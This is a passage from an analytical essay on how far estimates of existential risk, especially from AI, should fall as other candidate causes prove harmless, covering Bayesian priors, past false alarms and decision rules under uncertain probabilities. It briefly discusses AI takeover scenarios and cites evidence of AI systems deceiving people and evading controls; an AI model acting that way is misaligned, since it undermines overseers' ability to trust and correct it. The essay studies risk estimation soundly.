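The person with Beta(10, 90) is confident that the frequency is close to 10 per cent, as if she had already seen 100 cases, so nine more barely change her estimate. A person with Beta(1, 9) reasons as if she had seen only ten cases, so nine more nearly halve her estimate.

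Beta(0.1, 0.9) carries only as much weight as one observed case. Someone who holds it thinks the frequency is about as likely as not to be below 1 in 1,000, but she also sees an 8 per cent chance that it is above one half. Her 10 per cent estimate is an average of two possibilities, one in which almost nothing could end humanity and one in which most things on the list could. When the first cause proves harmless, the second possibility becomes much less likely and her estimate drops by half.

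If 10 per cent of candidate causes are deadly, nine in a row will prove harmless about 39 per cent of the time. If half are deadly, the chance is 1 in 512. The nine harmless results therefore nearly rule out the possibility that most candidates are deadly, but they are only 2.4 times as probable if 1 per cent are deadly as if 10 per cent are. The more a person's estimate came from a fear that humanity is fragile in general, the further it should fall.

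Some people need not lower the estimate at all. Garfinkel (bgarfinkel on the EA Forum) argues that closer study usually makes a risk look smaller. He thinks it reasonable to start at around 10 per cent for many risks, and to expect a much clearer view to reduce the worry nine times in ten. Climate researchers can get that clearer view from tested models and the effects of past temperature changes, but people studying AI have to rely on loose analogies, abstract arguments with ambiguous concepts, and the single precedent of human evolution. They can believe that they would probably worry less about AI if they understood it better, and still worry about it more than about climate change, because they can't exclude the small chance that they would find it far worse.

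If her estimate has a nine in ten chance of falling to zero and a one in ten chance of rising to certainty, the average is 10 per cent, so she should keep it there for now even though it will probably fall. She also expected most of the other causes to prove harmless, so she learned little about AI when they did. She should lower her estimate only if the results were more reassuring than she expected.

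Under the high-risk assumption, the last cause is certain to be dangerous whatever the frequency, so the last column of the table is the same in every row. But a shared frequency makes that assumption harder to justify. When the causes were independent, a warning sign with a Bayes factor of 9 gave the tenth cause a 50 per cent chance of being dangerous after nine exclusions. With a shared frequency, the same sign gives it a 48 per cent chance in the top row, 33 per cent in the middle row and 8 per cent in the bottom row. Reaching 50 per cent in the bottom row would require a sign with a Bayes factor of 99.

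### Are people simply hard to kill?

The resilience Thorstad describes is a plausible shared factor, because an island community that could outlast a nuclear winter might also outlast an epidemic. The finding that some countries could probably still feed themselves after a nuclear war is therefore also relevant to other disasters.

This argument applies best to disasters that don't seek out survivors, because numbers and distance protect people much better from an asteroid than from an enemy who keeps looking. Imagine 100 isolated communities, any of which could eventually repopulate the Earth, and a disaster with a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that it destroys all 100 is about 1 in 38,000. But suppose an attacker has the same 90 per cent chance on each attempt and can return to any community that survives. After four attempts, each community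 has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of having survived, and the chance that all 100 are gone is 99 per cent.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, divide the case for AI risk into two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Human resilience bears only on the second premise, and it offers little protection against a system that is extremely powerful and wants everyone dead. A better sceptical reply, made by some teams in the forecasting tournament, is that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places. But that is a claim about what an AI would want, so research on volcanoes and nuclear winter can't support it. Resilience is also irrelevant if people survive but permanently lose control of their future, which would still be an existential catastrophe.

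Engineered pathogens fall between natural disasters and AI. A virus doesn't search for survivors, but a person could release it in many places. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, quotes an interview in which Ord worried that cheaper biotechnology would make the pool of people able to use it thousands or millions of times larger, and so more likely to include one of the very few who want to cause a worldwide catastrophe. Asteroids and volcanoes provide no precedent for such an attack. But cheaper biotechnology also helps the people who detect outbreaks and develop vaccines, and they far outnumber those who want to cause a catastrophe. An attacker would also have to overcome the same distances and natural resistance that limit ordinary diseases. So human resilience is a good reason to lower the estimated risk of extinction from engineered pandemics, but a weaker reason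 to lower the estimate for AI.

### Old dangers and new ones

Another objection is that the examined causes are a poor sample. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) rejects using past technologies to dismiss the danger from AI, because technology now changes faster than people can adjust and more capable technologies may bring bigger problems. But it also recommends learning from nuclear weapons and other catastrophic risks. That is sensible, but it leaves open which parts of the past are relevant.

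Natural causes are the easiest to exclude, because we already know from humanity's long survival that they rarely threaten extinction. That would be true however dangerous new technologies were, so ruling out natural causes is hardly evidence about AI.

Nuclear war, climate change, and other environmental damage are the only remaining causes in Ord's table that are both recent and well studied. Counting only these three lowers the estimate for the next cause from 10 per cent to 9.7, 7.7, or 2.5 per cent, depending on the starting view. Even these reductions are too large, because researchers have come much closer to ruling out extinction from these causes than ruling out a collapse with no recovery.

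A sceptic could add to the list new technologies that people once feared would destroy the world. In *Don’t Worry*, a blog post, Anders Sandberg discusses the fear that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere, which Konopinski, Marvin and Teller examined in a Los Alamos report of 1946. Writers had imagined since the early twentieth century that nuclear reactions could blow up the world. Sandberg thinks the idea had some basis. Scientists knew that atomic nuclei held vast amounts of energy and that fissile isotopes occur throughout the Earth, and Leo Szilard's insight in 1933 made a chain reaction at least conceivable.

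Thorstad's argument relies on cases like this one, in which informed people took a frightening story about a new technology seriously until a calculation showed it was wrong. The fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole is another, though fewer experts shared it. Adding both brings the number of relevant cases to five and the three estimates to 9.5, 6.7 and 1.7 per cent. However, physicists dismissed these fears using facts about nuclei and black holes, which have no bearing on software or viruses. The two cases are evidence about AI only if we think frightening stories about new technology tend to be wrong for some common reason.

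### Who has been crying wolf?

One reason the examined causes and the others might fail together is that the same sort of people tell the stories about both. When the boy in the fable raises false alarms, the villagers learn to ignore him. They may also conclude that wolves are rarer than they thought, but that is a separate lesson, which they could learn just as well if the boy said nothing.

Suppose a wolf comes on 1 night in 100. A careful boy cries out on 90 per cent of the nights with a wolf and 1 per cent of the others, so when he cries, the chance of a wolf is about 48 per cent. A careless boy cries out just as often when there is a wolf, but also on half of the other nights, so his cry raises the chance from 1 per cent to only 1.8 per cent. If he cried every night, his cry would not be evidence either way, and the chance would stay at 1 per cent rather than fall below it.

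So a bad record of past warnings should matter most to people who rely on others' alarm. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10 per cent only because she trusts those who worry about it should return to the estimate she would have made without them. If she reached 10 per cent by working through the arguments, she has less reason to change her mind, though she might ask whether similar reasoning misled people before.

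Pierson suggested that since some extraordinary claims turn out to be true and important, it might be worth sifting through the false ones to find them. Thorstad compared this to looking for a needle in a haystack, and replied that its value depends on how likely we are to recognise a needle and how likely we are to mistake a piece of hay for one. The ratio of the first probability to the second is the Bayes factor of an alarm. He thinks people often make this mistake, and that wealthy Americans trying to protect the future in the 1930s would quite plausibly have funded eugenics.

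Some famous predictions of catastrophe were badly wrong. Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, recalls that in 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, thinking of nuclear war, put the odds at three to one against humanity surviving the century. Five years later the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would die of famine in the 1970s. Famines did occur that decade, but none on that scale. Because Ehrlich's forecast was specific, its failure fairly counts against him, although hundreds of millions of deaths would not have meant extinction.

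Russell's forecast is harder to score. He gave humanity a 1 in 4 chance of lasting until 2000, and it did. Someone who had put the risk at 1 per cent would have given survival about four times the probability Russell did, so he loses some credibility, but one result can't show how likely a nuclear war was in 1963.

Nanotechnology is the most relevant example, because some of the people who feared it went on to warn about AI. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a 2022 post, Garfinkel reviewed the predictions of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has said that misaligned AI is almost certain to kill everyone. Yudkowsky had earlier expected nanotechnology to cause human extinction in the near future. Garfinkel also lists Yudkowsky's prediction that his own team could build artificial general intelligence before 2010. Garfinkel deliberately chose poor predictions and said that a fuller review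 would give a better impression, but he thought these were enough to show that the record was at least "pretty mixed".

In Thorstad's less kind account, Yudkowsky was so afraid of self-replicating nanobots that he founded an institute to build a superintelligent AI, the only thing he thought could stop them, and later announced that such an AI would kill us all unless we stopped it.

That is a good reason not to trust Yudkowsky's dates or his degree of confidence, but it is weaker evidence about nanotechnology itself. Nobody has built the machines he feared, so we don't know whether they would be dangerous, and Ord still included nanotechnology in his table. Nanotechnology could cause a catastrophe even if it arrives later than Yudkowsky predicted, so we shouldn't count it among the harmless cases.

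*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) raises a similar problem when it objects that the intelligence explosion has gone sixty years without empirical validation. The mathematician I. J. Good put forward the idea in 1965. He thought that a machine cleverer than any person could design even cleverer machines, and so on. The absence of an explosion is evidence against his idea only to the extent that the machines of those sixty years were capable enough to start one.

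### Should successful warnings count?

The people who worry about existential risk have also been right about some things. Pierson pointed out to Thorstad that effective altruists were concerned about pandemics before Covid and about AI long before most of the public. Thorstad agreed that they were one of the few groups warning about pandemics. But he said their record should be judged by what they had warned of, which was pandemics and AI systems that would cause an existential catastrophe, and that there was still little evidence for either.

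He is right that Covid doesn't confirm the larger claim. It killed well under 1 per cent of humanity, and many epidemiologists who never mentioned extinction had expected a similar pandemic. The early warnings show that effective altruists can notice a neglected problem, which is a reason to listen when they name one, but not that they can tell a disaster that kills millions from one that kills everybody.

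Thorstad also remarks that the extreme predictions "have not happened yet", but this is very weak evidence against them. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10 per cent over a century, spread evenly, would give a 99.5 per cent chance of no catastrophe in the first five years, and someone who thinks there is no risk would give 100 per cent. Five years without a catastrophe therefore do little to show which of them is right. Someone who warns every day in spring that the ice on a lake may have become too thin will usually be wrong, but skaters shouldn't feel safer with each day that it holds, because the ice is thinning.

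*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* points out that nobody would be left to record an extinction alarm that came true. So the record of such alarms was bound to consist entirely of failures, whatever we think of the anthropic shadow in general.

### Choosing the examples

It is easy to find a false alarm to make a point. In 1675 Charles II ordered England's coffee houses to close because he thought they encouraged sedition, and he soon had to withdraw the order. If someone argued that fears about AI must be exaggerated because fears about coffee were, we would learn only that false alarms sometimes happen, which we already knew. (The king had a point, too, since people did meet in coffee houses to criticise the government.)

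A longer list is better only if the items belong on it. Some Victorian doctors worried that railway travel could drive passengers mad, but that is not a prediction of human extinction, and it doesn't support the claim people sometimes make that every new technology, from trains to electricity, was once expected to end the world. The quiet outcome of the millennium bug, another popular example, doesn't show that there was never a problem, because programmers had spent years fixing the software before January 2000. Anyone who wants to make the opposite point can list dangers that people took too lightly, such as tobacco and lead in petrol.

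*Memetic Judo #1*, a post about people who dismiss worries about AI as doomsday prophecy, concludes that the argument from past failures is technically valid but weak. To strengthen it, someone would have to choose a category before looking at the outcomes, such as every warning by specialists that a new technology could end humanity, and then record whether each danger had proved impossible, been prevented or never been tested. Only the impossible ones would clearly belong among the k harmless cases in the formula.

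Poor foresight can also mean overlooking real dangers. The philosopher Don Howard, who thinks Elon Musk's warnings about AI are alarmist, gives the example of a report on technological trends that President Roosevelt commissioned in 1937. The report did not predict nuclear energy, radar, antibiotics, jet aircraft or computers, even though the science behind nearly all of them already existed. Howard uses the example to cast doubt on confident predictions about AI, but it gives as much reason to doubt a confident prediction that nothing dangerous is coming.

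### How far should the estimate fall?

We can put some of these objections into the model. Suppose someone's estimate for AI was 10 per cent before any of the research, and she thinks that, at most, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage are relevant to it. She sees an even chance that the same frequency governs AI and these older causes, and thinks that otherwise they are no evidence about AI. Her new estimate is halfway between the model's estimate and her original 10 per cent.

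| Starting view | Nine causes, all relevant | Three causes, all relevant | Three causes, with an even chance that they are relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(10, 90) | 9.2% | 9.7% | 9.9% |
| Beta(1, 9) | 5.3% | 7.7% | 8.8% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 1% | 2.5% | 6.3% |

With the even chance in the last column that the older causes are irrelevant, ruling them out can't bring her estimate below 5 per cent, however many researchers eliminate. To get from 10 per cent to 1 in 1,000 this way, she would have to be at least 99 per cent sure that whatever made the older causes harmless also applies to AI. The arguments about resilience and false alarms don't come close to justifying that much confidence, though they could come closer for the narrower claim that an engineered virus would fail to kill everyone.

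So some of the reduction Thorstad argues for is still justified, but for AI it is more likely to be small than large, unless a person's original worry came mostly from a sense that almost anything could destroy humanity. Ord's published 10 per cent may also already allow for these results, so lowering it because of them could count them twice.

The failed causes also don't explain much of the difference between Ord's and Thorstad's estimates. Suppose one person starts at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in 1,000, and both hold their views as firmly as if they had seen ten cases. After three relevant causes prove harmless, the first person's estimate falls to 1 in 13 and the second's to 1 in 1,300. Both estimates fall by the same proportion in response to the evidence, so they still differ by a factor of 100.

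## How much probability can a cause carry when little is known about it?

Most of the gap between Ord and Thorstad remains after accounting for past false alarms, so it must come mainly from how probable each thinks a cause is before seeing much evidence. Garfinkel gives some causes an initial probability of around 10 per cent. In a comment on *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, he used an example with two slot machines to show how people who do this can end up worrying most about the causes that are hard to study, without making any mistakes.

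### Two slot machines

Each machine either always pays or never pays, and the player gives each a 10 per cent chance of being the paying kind. She can pull the levers but can't see whether she has won. The first machine has a model number, so she can ring the manufacturer and ask about it, but the second has no markings.

There is a 90 per cent chance that the manufacturer will tell her the first machine never pays. If so, she should play the second, which she still gives a 10 per cent chance of paying. She thought the two machines were equally likely to pay until she rang, so her choice doesn't show a preference for machines she knows little about, though an onlooker might think it does.

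Worry about existential risk can become concentrated in the same way. The player never assumed that one of the machines must pay. After the call, her estimate of the chance that at least one pays falls from 19 per cent to 10 per cent.

If the player could find out about the second machine, her estimate would probably fall to zero, but there is a one in ten chance that it would rise to 100 per cent, so the average would still be 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, or 10 per cent. If the worst news could raise her estimate only to 50 per cent, the average would be 5 per cent, and her estimate should already be 5 per cent.

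Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10 per cent, but expects most further research to lower that estimate, should also be able to describe findings that would raise it a great deal, and think them reasonably likely. If she can't, her estimate is too high.

One reader objected that a player with many machines would eventually identify one that always paid, then play it and ignore the unmarked machine. The chance that none of the machines she can look up pays is 73 per cent with three machines, but only 12 per cent with twenty. Garfinkel replied that very few dangers look serious at first sight, and suggested nuclear war, AI, pandemics, nanotechnology, climate change and overpopulation. With such a short list, it would not be surprising if every cause that researchers could study well turned out to be harmless.

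The reader had another explanation, that societies stop doing things once they are known to be deadly. If so, the dangerous activities that continue will tend to be those whose danger nobody has yet proved. This might help explain why AI development continues, but it would not make AI any more likely to be dangerous.

Another reader compared the choice of causes to the standard statistics problem of a gambler learning which of many levers pays best. One good method is to pull the lever that could have the highest payoff, given the evidence so far. This works because the gambler learns most from levers she knows little about, although most of them turn out to be worse than she hoped. This is a good reason to spend money on studying AI risk, but it does not justify a higher estimate of the risk.

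### Is 10 per cent too high a start?

The first commenter on Garfinkel's post accepted the reasoning but not the number. He said that a great many things could make him think "maybe that could be a huge threat", and that he would expect to dismiss about 99 per cent of them later. Suppose he ends up assigning a probability of 1 per cent to those he dismisses and 100 per cent to the rest. His initial estimate for each should then be the average, 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1, or about 2 per cent.

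Garfinkel replied that he meant 10 per cent only for "the absolute most plausible category of risks". He thinks someone who first hears that a collapse in honeybee numbers might end humanity should usually start below 1 per cent. But in the 1960s and 1970s, when many serious people feared that overpopulation would exhaust the planet, he thinks a newcomer might reasonably have given them a 10 per cent chance of being right. Overpopulation did not prove to be a major existential risk, but on his account that doesn't show the newcomer was unreasonable, because she had put the chance that they were wrong at 90 per cent.

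Both positions lead to the same division of worry among the causes, because starting every cause at 2 per cent lowers the risk from AI by a factor of five without changing its share of the total risk much.

The objector added that 10 per cent might be easy to reach if many people had thought hard about a danger and were still worried. The starting figure then depends partly on how much we trust those people, whose record is mixed.

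Garfinkel's 10 per cent also isn't directly comparable with Ord's. It is the probability that a cause would lead to disaster "by default", whereas Ord's estimates allow for the efforts people will make to prevent one. If those efforts succeeded half the time, Garfinkel's starting point of 10 per cent would imply a 5 per cent chance of disaster.

### Implausible claims and powerful machines

Garfinkel's reply helps only someone who already agrees that AI belongs in the most plausible category. In *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, Pierson and Gibert asked Thorstad about a maxim he has often repeated, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He said that by "extraordinary" he just meant implausible, and that if someone asked him why a claim was implausible, "we're mostly back to priors". A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before considering the evidence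 in question.

The maxim can be stated exactly using Bayes factors. If a claim starts at 1 in 1,000, the odds against it are 999 to 1, and it needs evidence with a Bayes factor of 999 to become as likely as not. A claim that starts at 10 per cent needs a factor of only 9. A person can therefore use the maxim to work out how much evidence she needs once she has chosen a prior, but not to choose the prior.

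Pierson pointed out that in 1750, predictions that people would go to the Moon or eradicate smallpox would have sounded extraordinary. She accepted that thousands of equally strange predictions would have been false. To turn her example into a prior, we would need to know what fraction of such predictions come true, and nobody has measured it.

Thorstad bases his low prior on how rarely species die out from the kinds of causes on the list. One reader of *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* began instead with the power of the technology. He thought it plausible that people would build AI systems more powerful than humans within a century. He suggested that starting at 50 per cent for such a powerful technology "might not be unreasonable", even without a detailed account of how it would kill anyone. He cited Joe Carlsmith's remark, in a report on AI systems that seek power,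 that creating agents far more intelligent than ourselves is "playing with fire".

His argument has two steps, each with its own probability. If there is an even chance of such machines this century, and an even chance that they would cause an existential catastrophe, the risk is 25 per cent. A sceptic could accept the first figure but put the second at 1 in 500, which makes the risk 0.1 per cent. Evidence that AI systems are becoming more capable raises only the first figure. The disagreement is mostly about the second, and even the AI experts in the forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction at only 6 per cent if such AI arrived.

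People who are very worried about AI sometimes ask how the world would look different if AI were not going to kill everyone. Garfinkel observes that this question makes sense only if someone starts with a high probability and needs evidence to lower it. He starts with a low probability and expects others to give him reasons to raise it. He says his argument doesn't apply to people who find the existing case for AI risk nearly decisive, since they don't think the danger is hard to assess.

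The discussion of *The basic argument for AI safety* includes a similar dispute over how soon people might build artificial superintelligence. One side holds that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1 per cent chance of it within five years. The other replies that it could arrive in any of many decades, so the chance for any single decade is very small. Each side presents its figure as the natural default. But the second figure depends on how many decades we count. With 100 possible decades, each gets 1 per cent, and with 10,000, each gets 0.01 per cent. Counting decades also ignores what we know about the present one, such as how much money and effort companies are putting into AI.

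More evidence normally brings people with different priors closer to agreement, but the evidence about an inscrutable cause is usually too weak to do so. The table shows how two people would respond to the same findings.

| Bayes factor of the evidence | Starts at 50% | Starts at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.2% |
| 9 | 90% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 99% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 91% |

If recent evidence of AI systems deceiving people and evading controls had a Bayes factor of 2, or even 9, the second person's probability would still be below 1 per cent. Three findings with a factor of 10 each would multiply to 1,000 and raise her probability to 50 per cent, but only if they were independent. Three arguments that all rely on the same analogy with human evolution would count for much less.

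If researchers found a test that dangerous AI systems almost always failed and harmless ones almost always passed, people's priors would soon stop mattering. But AI risk would then be largely a scrutable cause. While it remains inscrutable, a person's estimate will stay fairly close to her prior.

### The nontrivial probability gambit

Some people think the prior doesn't need to be high. *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (Chappell, 2025) argues that even a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation. Expected value is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding the products. If a project would save a billion lives on one theory of the future and none on any other, a 1 per cent chance that the theory is true gives the project an expected value of ten million lives. Showing that the theory is probably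 false is therefore not enough to show that the project is a poor one.

Chappell was defending the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. If that is true, surviving this century would probably secure a very long future. If risk stays high instead, a later catastrophe would probably destroy humanity anyway, so preventing one now would achieve much less.

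In December 2025, Thorstad answered on Reflective Altruism and called this style of argument the "nontrivial probability gambit". He objected that people who use it assign a probability such as 1 per cent to a disputed claim without offering new evidence for it.

Thorstad compared the gambit to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because there is some chance of an infinite reward. The traditional reply is that some other god might punish believers, and that one could invent endless gods. Thorstad invented a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols for ever. The stakes would be enormous, but he says he would be willing to give it a probability below 10^−100. We have to compare how plausible such claims are, and naming more of them doesn't help us do that.

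He also argued that most strong claims about the far future must have very low probabilities, because so many of them exclude one another. At most 100 mutually exclusive claims can have a probability of 1 per cent or more. The versions of the time of perils hypothesis that support the largest estimates of value combine several strong claims. They require risk to be very high today, to fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then to stay low for a million years or more. If four such claims each had a 10 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier ones were true, the chance that all four were true would be 1 in 10,000.

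This is a good objection to detailed predictions about the next million years, but it applies less well to an estimate for a single cause this century. "AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100" covers many different sequences of events, and it doesn't compete with similar claims about pathogens or nuclear war the way one invented god competes with another. The number of possible futures therefore doesn't make its probability tiny. If the probability is tiny, there must be another reason, such as human resilience.

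Thorstad's last objection concerns assigning low probabilities to several doubtful claims in the same argument. Suppose an estimate makes a project a million times better than preventing malaria, but only if three doubtful claims are all true. If the claims are independent and the project's defender gives each a 1 per cent chance, the project's expected value falls by a factor of a million, which cancels its advantage. The loss matters even more to people who ignore extremely small probabilities. Thorstad cites a cut-off of 5 × 10^−16 from the philosopher Bradley Monton. Eight independent claims at 1 per cent each have a 10^−16 chance of all being true, which is below that cut-off.

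Chappell replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had been explaining how expected value works, not trying to persuade anyone who thought the probability negligible. He had done so because Thorstad had called the case for the time of perils "inconclusive" in an earlier paper, as though that were enough to dismiss it. His post had also made an exception for cases in which an equally credible possibility cancels out the high stakes, and he did not think the time of carols was remotely as credible as the time of perils. Another commenter suggested that the real dispute was whether the hypothesis should get a very low probability, and said he would probably side with Chappell if "very low" meant below about 1 in 10,000.

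Chappell is right that "probably false" doesn't mean "safe to ignore", and Thorstad is right that someone still has to justify the 1 per cent. Neither point is evidence that AI is as dangerous as Ord thinks. The size of the stakes affects how much we should care about a 1 per cent risk, but it doesn't justify raising the estimate to 10 per cent.

### Treating uncertainty as safety

People can also make the opposite mistake, concluding that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a blog post from soon after the release of GPT-4, Scott Alexander accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of reasoning this way about AI.

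Cowen wrote that nobody could foresee the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels when people began using them, and that the same is true of AI. He accepted that AI might end humanity, but called this a distant possibility, like every other future people might imagine, and thought we should go ahead with AI. Alexander considered three ways to improve this argument.

One answer is that things very rarely kill humanity, so we should keep our estimate very low until someone gives us a strong reason to raise it. This is close to Thorstad's view. Alexander asks us to imagine that astronomers see a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. We would have no idea what it would do, but few people would find the low rate of past extinctions reassuring.

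He adds that anyone can choose past cases to get the answer they want. None of the roughly 100 major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has wiped out humanity. But by Alexander's count, a human-like species has produced a more intelligent successor about a dozen times, and the successor has wiped out its predecessor every time. If we start by treating every frequency as equally credible, the first record implies about a 1 per cent chance that the next case ends in extinction, and the second implies about 93 per cent. Neither set of cases closely resembles AI, so we would need a separate argument for preferring one to the other, based on what we think AI will be like.

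Cowen might instead mean that extinction is just one of perhaps 100 possible outcomes, so its probability is about 1 per cent. Alexander replies that there are dozens of possible reasons for the starship's visit, and that by this logic we could make ourselves safer merely by thinking of more. Counting the scenarios does not give their probabilities, because they are not equally specific or equally likely.

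The third reading is that a claim nobody can prove should get a probability of zero. Alexander's counterexample comes from the beginning of the Covid pandemic, when some doctors said there was no evidence that the virus could spread between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, so the lack of evidence was no reason to expect that the virus couldn't spread this way.

Thorstad avoids this last mistake. When he says that there is no evidence of danger from AI, he means that he has found no reason to raise his low initial estimate, and he gives reasons for that estimate. Someone without such reasons can't justify the same estimate just by pointing out how little we know.

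Alexander put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33 per cent. He also wrote that if we are totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", we should give it 50 per cent. But total ignorance is no better a reason for 50 per cent than for zero. His rule resembles the counting he had just rejected, with two possibilities instead of 100. If we gave each of six unstudied causes 50 per cent and treated them as independent, the probability that at least one was a real danger would be about 98 per cent.

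Cowen also thinks that destruction is easier to describe than all the ways a society might adapt, so people who argue about the future for long enough tend to talk themselves into pessimism. The experiments on unpacking support him to some extent, since people found an event more probable after seeing its parts listed. This is a reason to distrust an estimate that has risen only because someone described the scenario in more detail, but not to think the estimate should have started near zero.

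### A range instead of a number

If neither zero nor 50 per cent represents ignorance, perhaps no single number does. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that giving every event a precise probability is one of many ways to model uncertainty, and that it becomes less suitable as uncertainty grows. He said many philosophers would then consider using a set or an interval of probabilities.

*Subjective probabilities should be sharp* discusses an example from Adam Elga. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should we be that the next object will be toothpaste? We also know almost nothing about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but the symmetry between odd and even makes 50 per cent a natural answer. We have no such symmetry to guide us with the bag, and some philosophers, including James Joyce,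 Isaac Levi and Peter Walley, think our confidence may then be a range, such as 10 to 80 per cent.

We can picture such a range as a committee whose members each have a precise estimate and change it in the ordinary way when evidence arrives. The committee's view is the spread of those estimates. The player at the slot machines, by contrast, has a single estimate. It might easily move to zero or to certainty, but for now it is exactly 10 per cent, so she knows which bets to accept.

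Suppose the committee's estimates of the probability that the tenth cause is a real danger range from 0.01 to 10 per cent. The other nine causes each have a 10 per cent probability, as before, and all ten are independent.

| Causes ruled out | Tenth cause (no assumption) | At least one is a real danger (no assumption) | Tenth cause (high-risk assumption) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01–10% | 61–65% | 0.02–15% |
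| 5 | 0.01–10% | 34–41% | 0.03–24% |
| 8 | 0.01–10% | 10–19% | 0.1–53% |
| 9 | 0.01–10% | 0.01–10% | 100% |

Ruling out the other nine causes doesn't change the range of estimates for the tenth. Every member's estimate of the probability that there is any real danger falls, as Thorstad says it should. But the members nearly agreed on that probability at first, because most of it came from the nine causes on which they agreed. With only the tenth left, one member's estimate is 1,000 times another's, so the committee has much less idea how low the risk is.

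If some members also think the causes have something in common, they will lower their estimates for the tenth cause as the others prove harmless. The top of the range will stay at 10 per cent as long as one member who started at 10 per cent thinks the causes are unrelated.

Under the high-risk assumption, the range first grows wider and then disappears. Once nine causes are gone, a member who began at 1 in 10,000 is as certain as one who began at 1 in 10. Nobody has learned anything about the tenth cause, so this agreement comes entirely from the assumption. (A member who began at exactly zero could not make the assumption at that point, because he would have ruled out every case in which it was true.)

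Ordinary evidence of danger, by contrast, would make every member more worried but leave them disagreeing about whether the danger is remote or likely. After the nine exclusions, a warning sign with a Bayes factor of 9 would move the range to between 0.09 and 50 per cent, and one with a factor of 100 would move it to between 1 and 92 per cent.

A range of probabilities doesn't support either side of the dispute about AI. Someone whose range runs from 0.01 to 10 per cent can't say whether the risk is low or high. To conclude with Thorstad that it is low, she would have to exclude the top of the range, which requires the kind of argument about priors that using a range was meant to avoid.

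DiGiovanni defends indeterminate estimates by arguing that choosing a single number means favouring some ways of weighing the evidence with little or no reason. One reply is that the ends of a range are arbitrary too. The evidence about AI gives no reason to set the lowest reasonable figure at 0.01 per cent rather than 0.02 or 0.001.

### Acting on a range

A range shows ignorance better than a single number does, but it is often less useful for making decisions. Suppose a government can pay for one of two programmes. A vaccination campaign would certainly save a million lives. A safety programme would remove one hundredth of the risk that AI kills everyone this century. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, the safety programme would save 8,000 lives on average if that risk is 0.01 per cent and 8 million if it is 10 per cent, so a government that knows only this range cannot tell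 which programme would save more lives on average.

*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* discusses one rule for such cases, called maximality. This rule excludes an option only if every member of the committee prefers the same alternative to it. Here the members disagree, so the government may choose either programme.

Two stricter rules each give an answer, but the answers conflict, even though both rules sound cautious. If officials choose the programme with the larger lowest estimated benefit, they will pay for vaccines, which save a million lives on that estimate, compared with 8,000 for AI safety. If they try to avoid the biggest possible mistake, they will pay for AI safety, because choosing vaccines could save 7 million fewer lives on average, while choosing AI safety could save just under a million fewer.

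Taking the middle of the range doesn't settle the matter either. Halfway between 0.01 and 10 per cent is about 5 per cent, which favours AI safety. But if officials measure the range in orders of magnitude, the midpoint is about 0.3 per cent, which favours vaccines.

Elga thinks ranges lead to a worse problem. Suppose a person's probability for some claim runs from 10 to 80 per cent. She is offered a bet that loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and then a second bet that wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Under maximality she may refuse both, since each has an expected loss at one end of her range. But together the bets pay $5 whatever happens, and refusing a certain $5 seems irrational. Elga concludes that her probability should be a single number. Defenders of ranges can answer that she should plan for both bets together, though that is harder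 when decisions come up years apart and in different departments.

The range of probabilities matters less when the stakes are large enough. If officials also count ten trillion people who might live in the future, the safety programme is worth at least 10 million lives on average, even at a probability of 0.01 per cent, so every member of the committee prefers it. Chappell has this kind of case in mind. Thorstad would reply that the estimate of ten trillion people also needs evidence.

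Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that professional long-range planners often avoid forecasting probabilities. They build scenarios instead, or use methods such as info-gap decision theory, which measures how wrong an estimate could be before a plan stops being acceptable. In the example with only present people, the two programmes are equally good when the risk from AI is 1.25 per cent. Officials who can't agree on a probability can ask whether it is above or below that figure. Ord's estimate is above it, and the roughly 1 in 600 that Thorstad has suggested for all causes together is below it, so officials would still have to decide whose starting estimate to trust.
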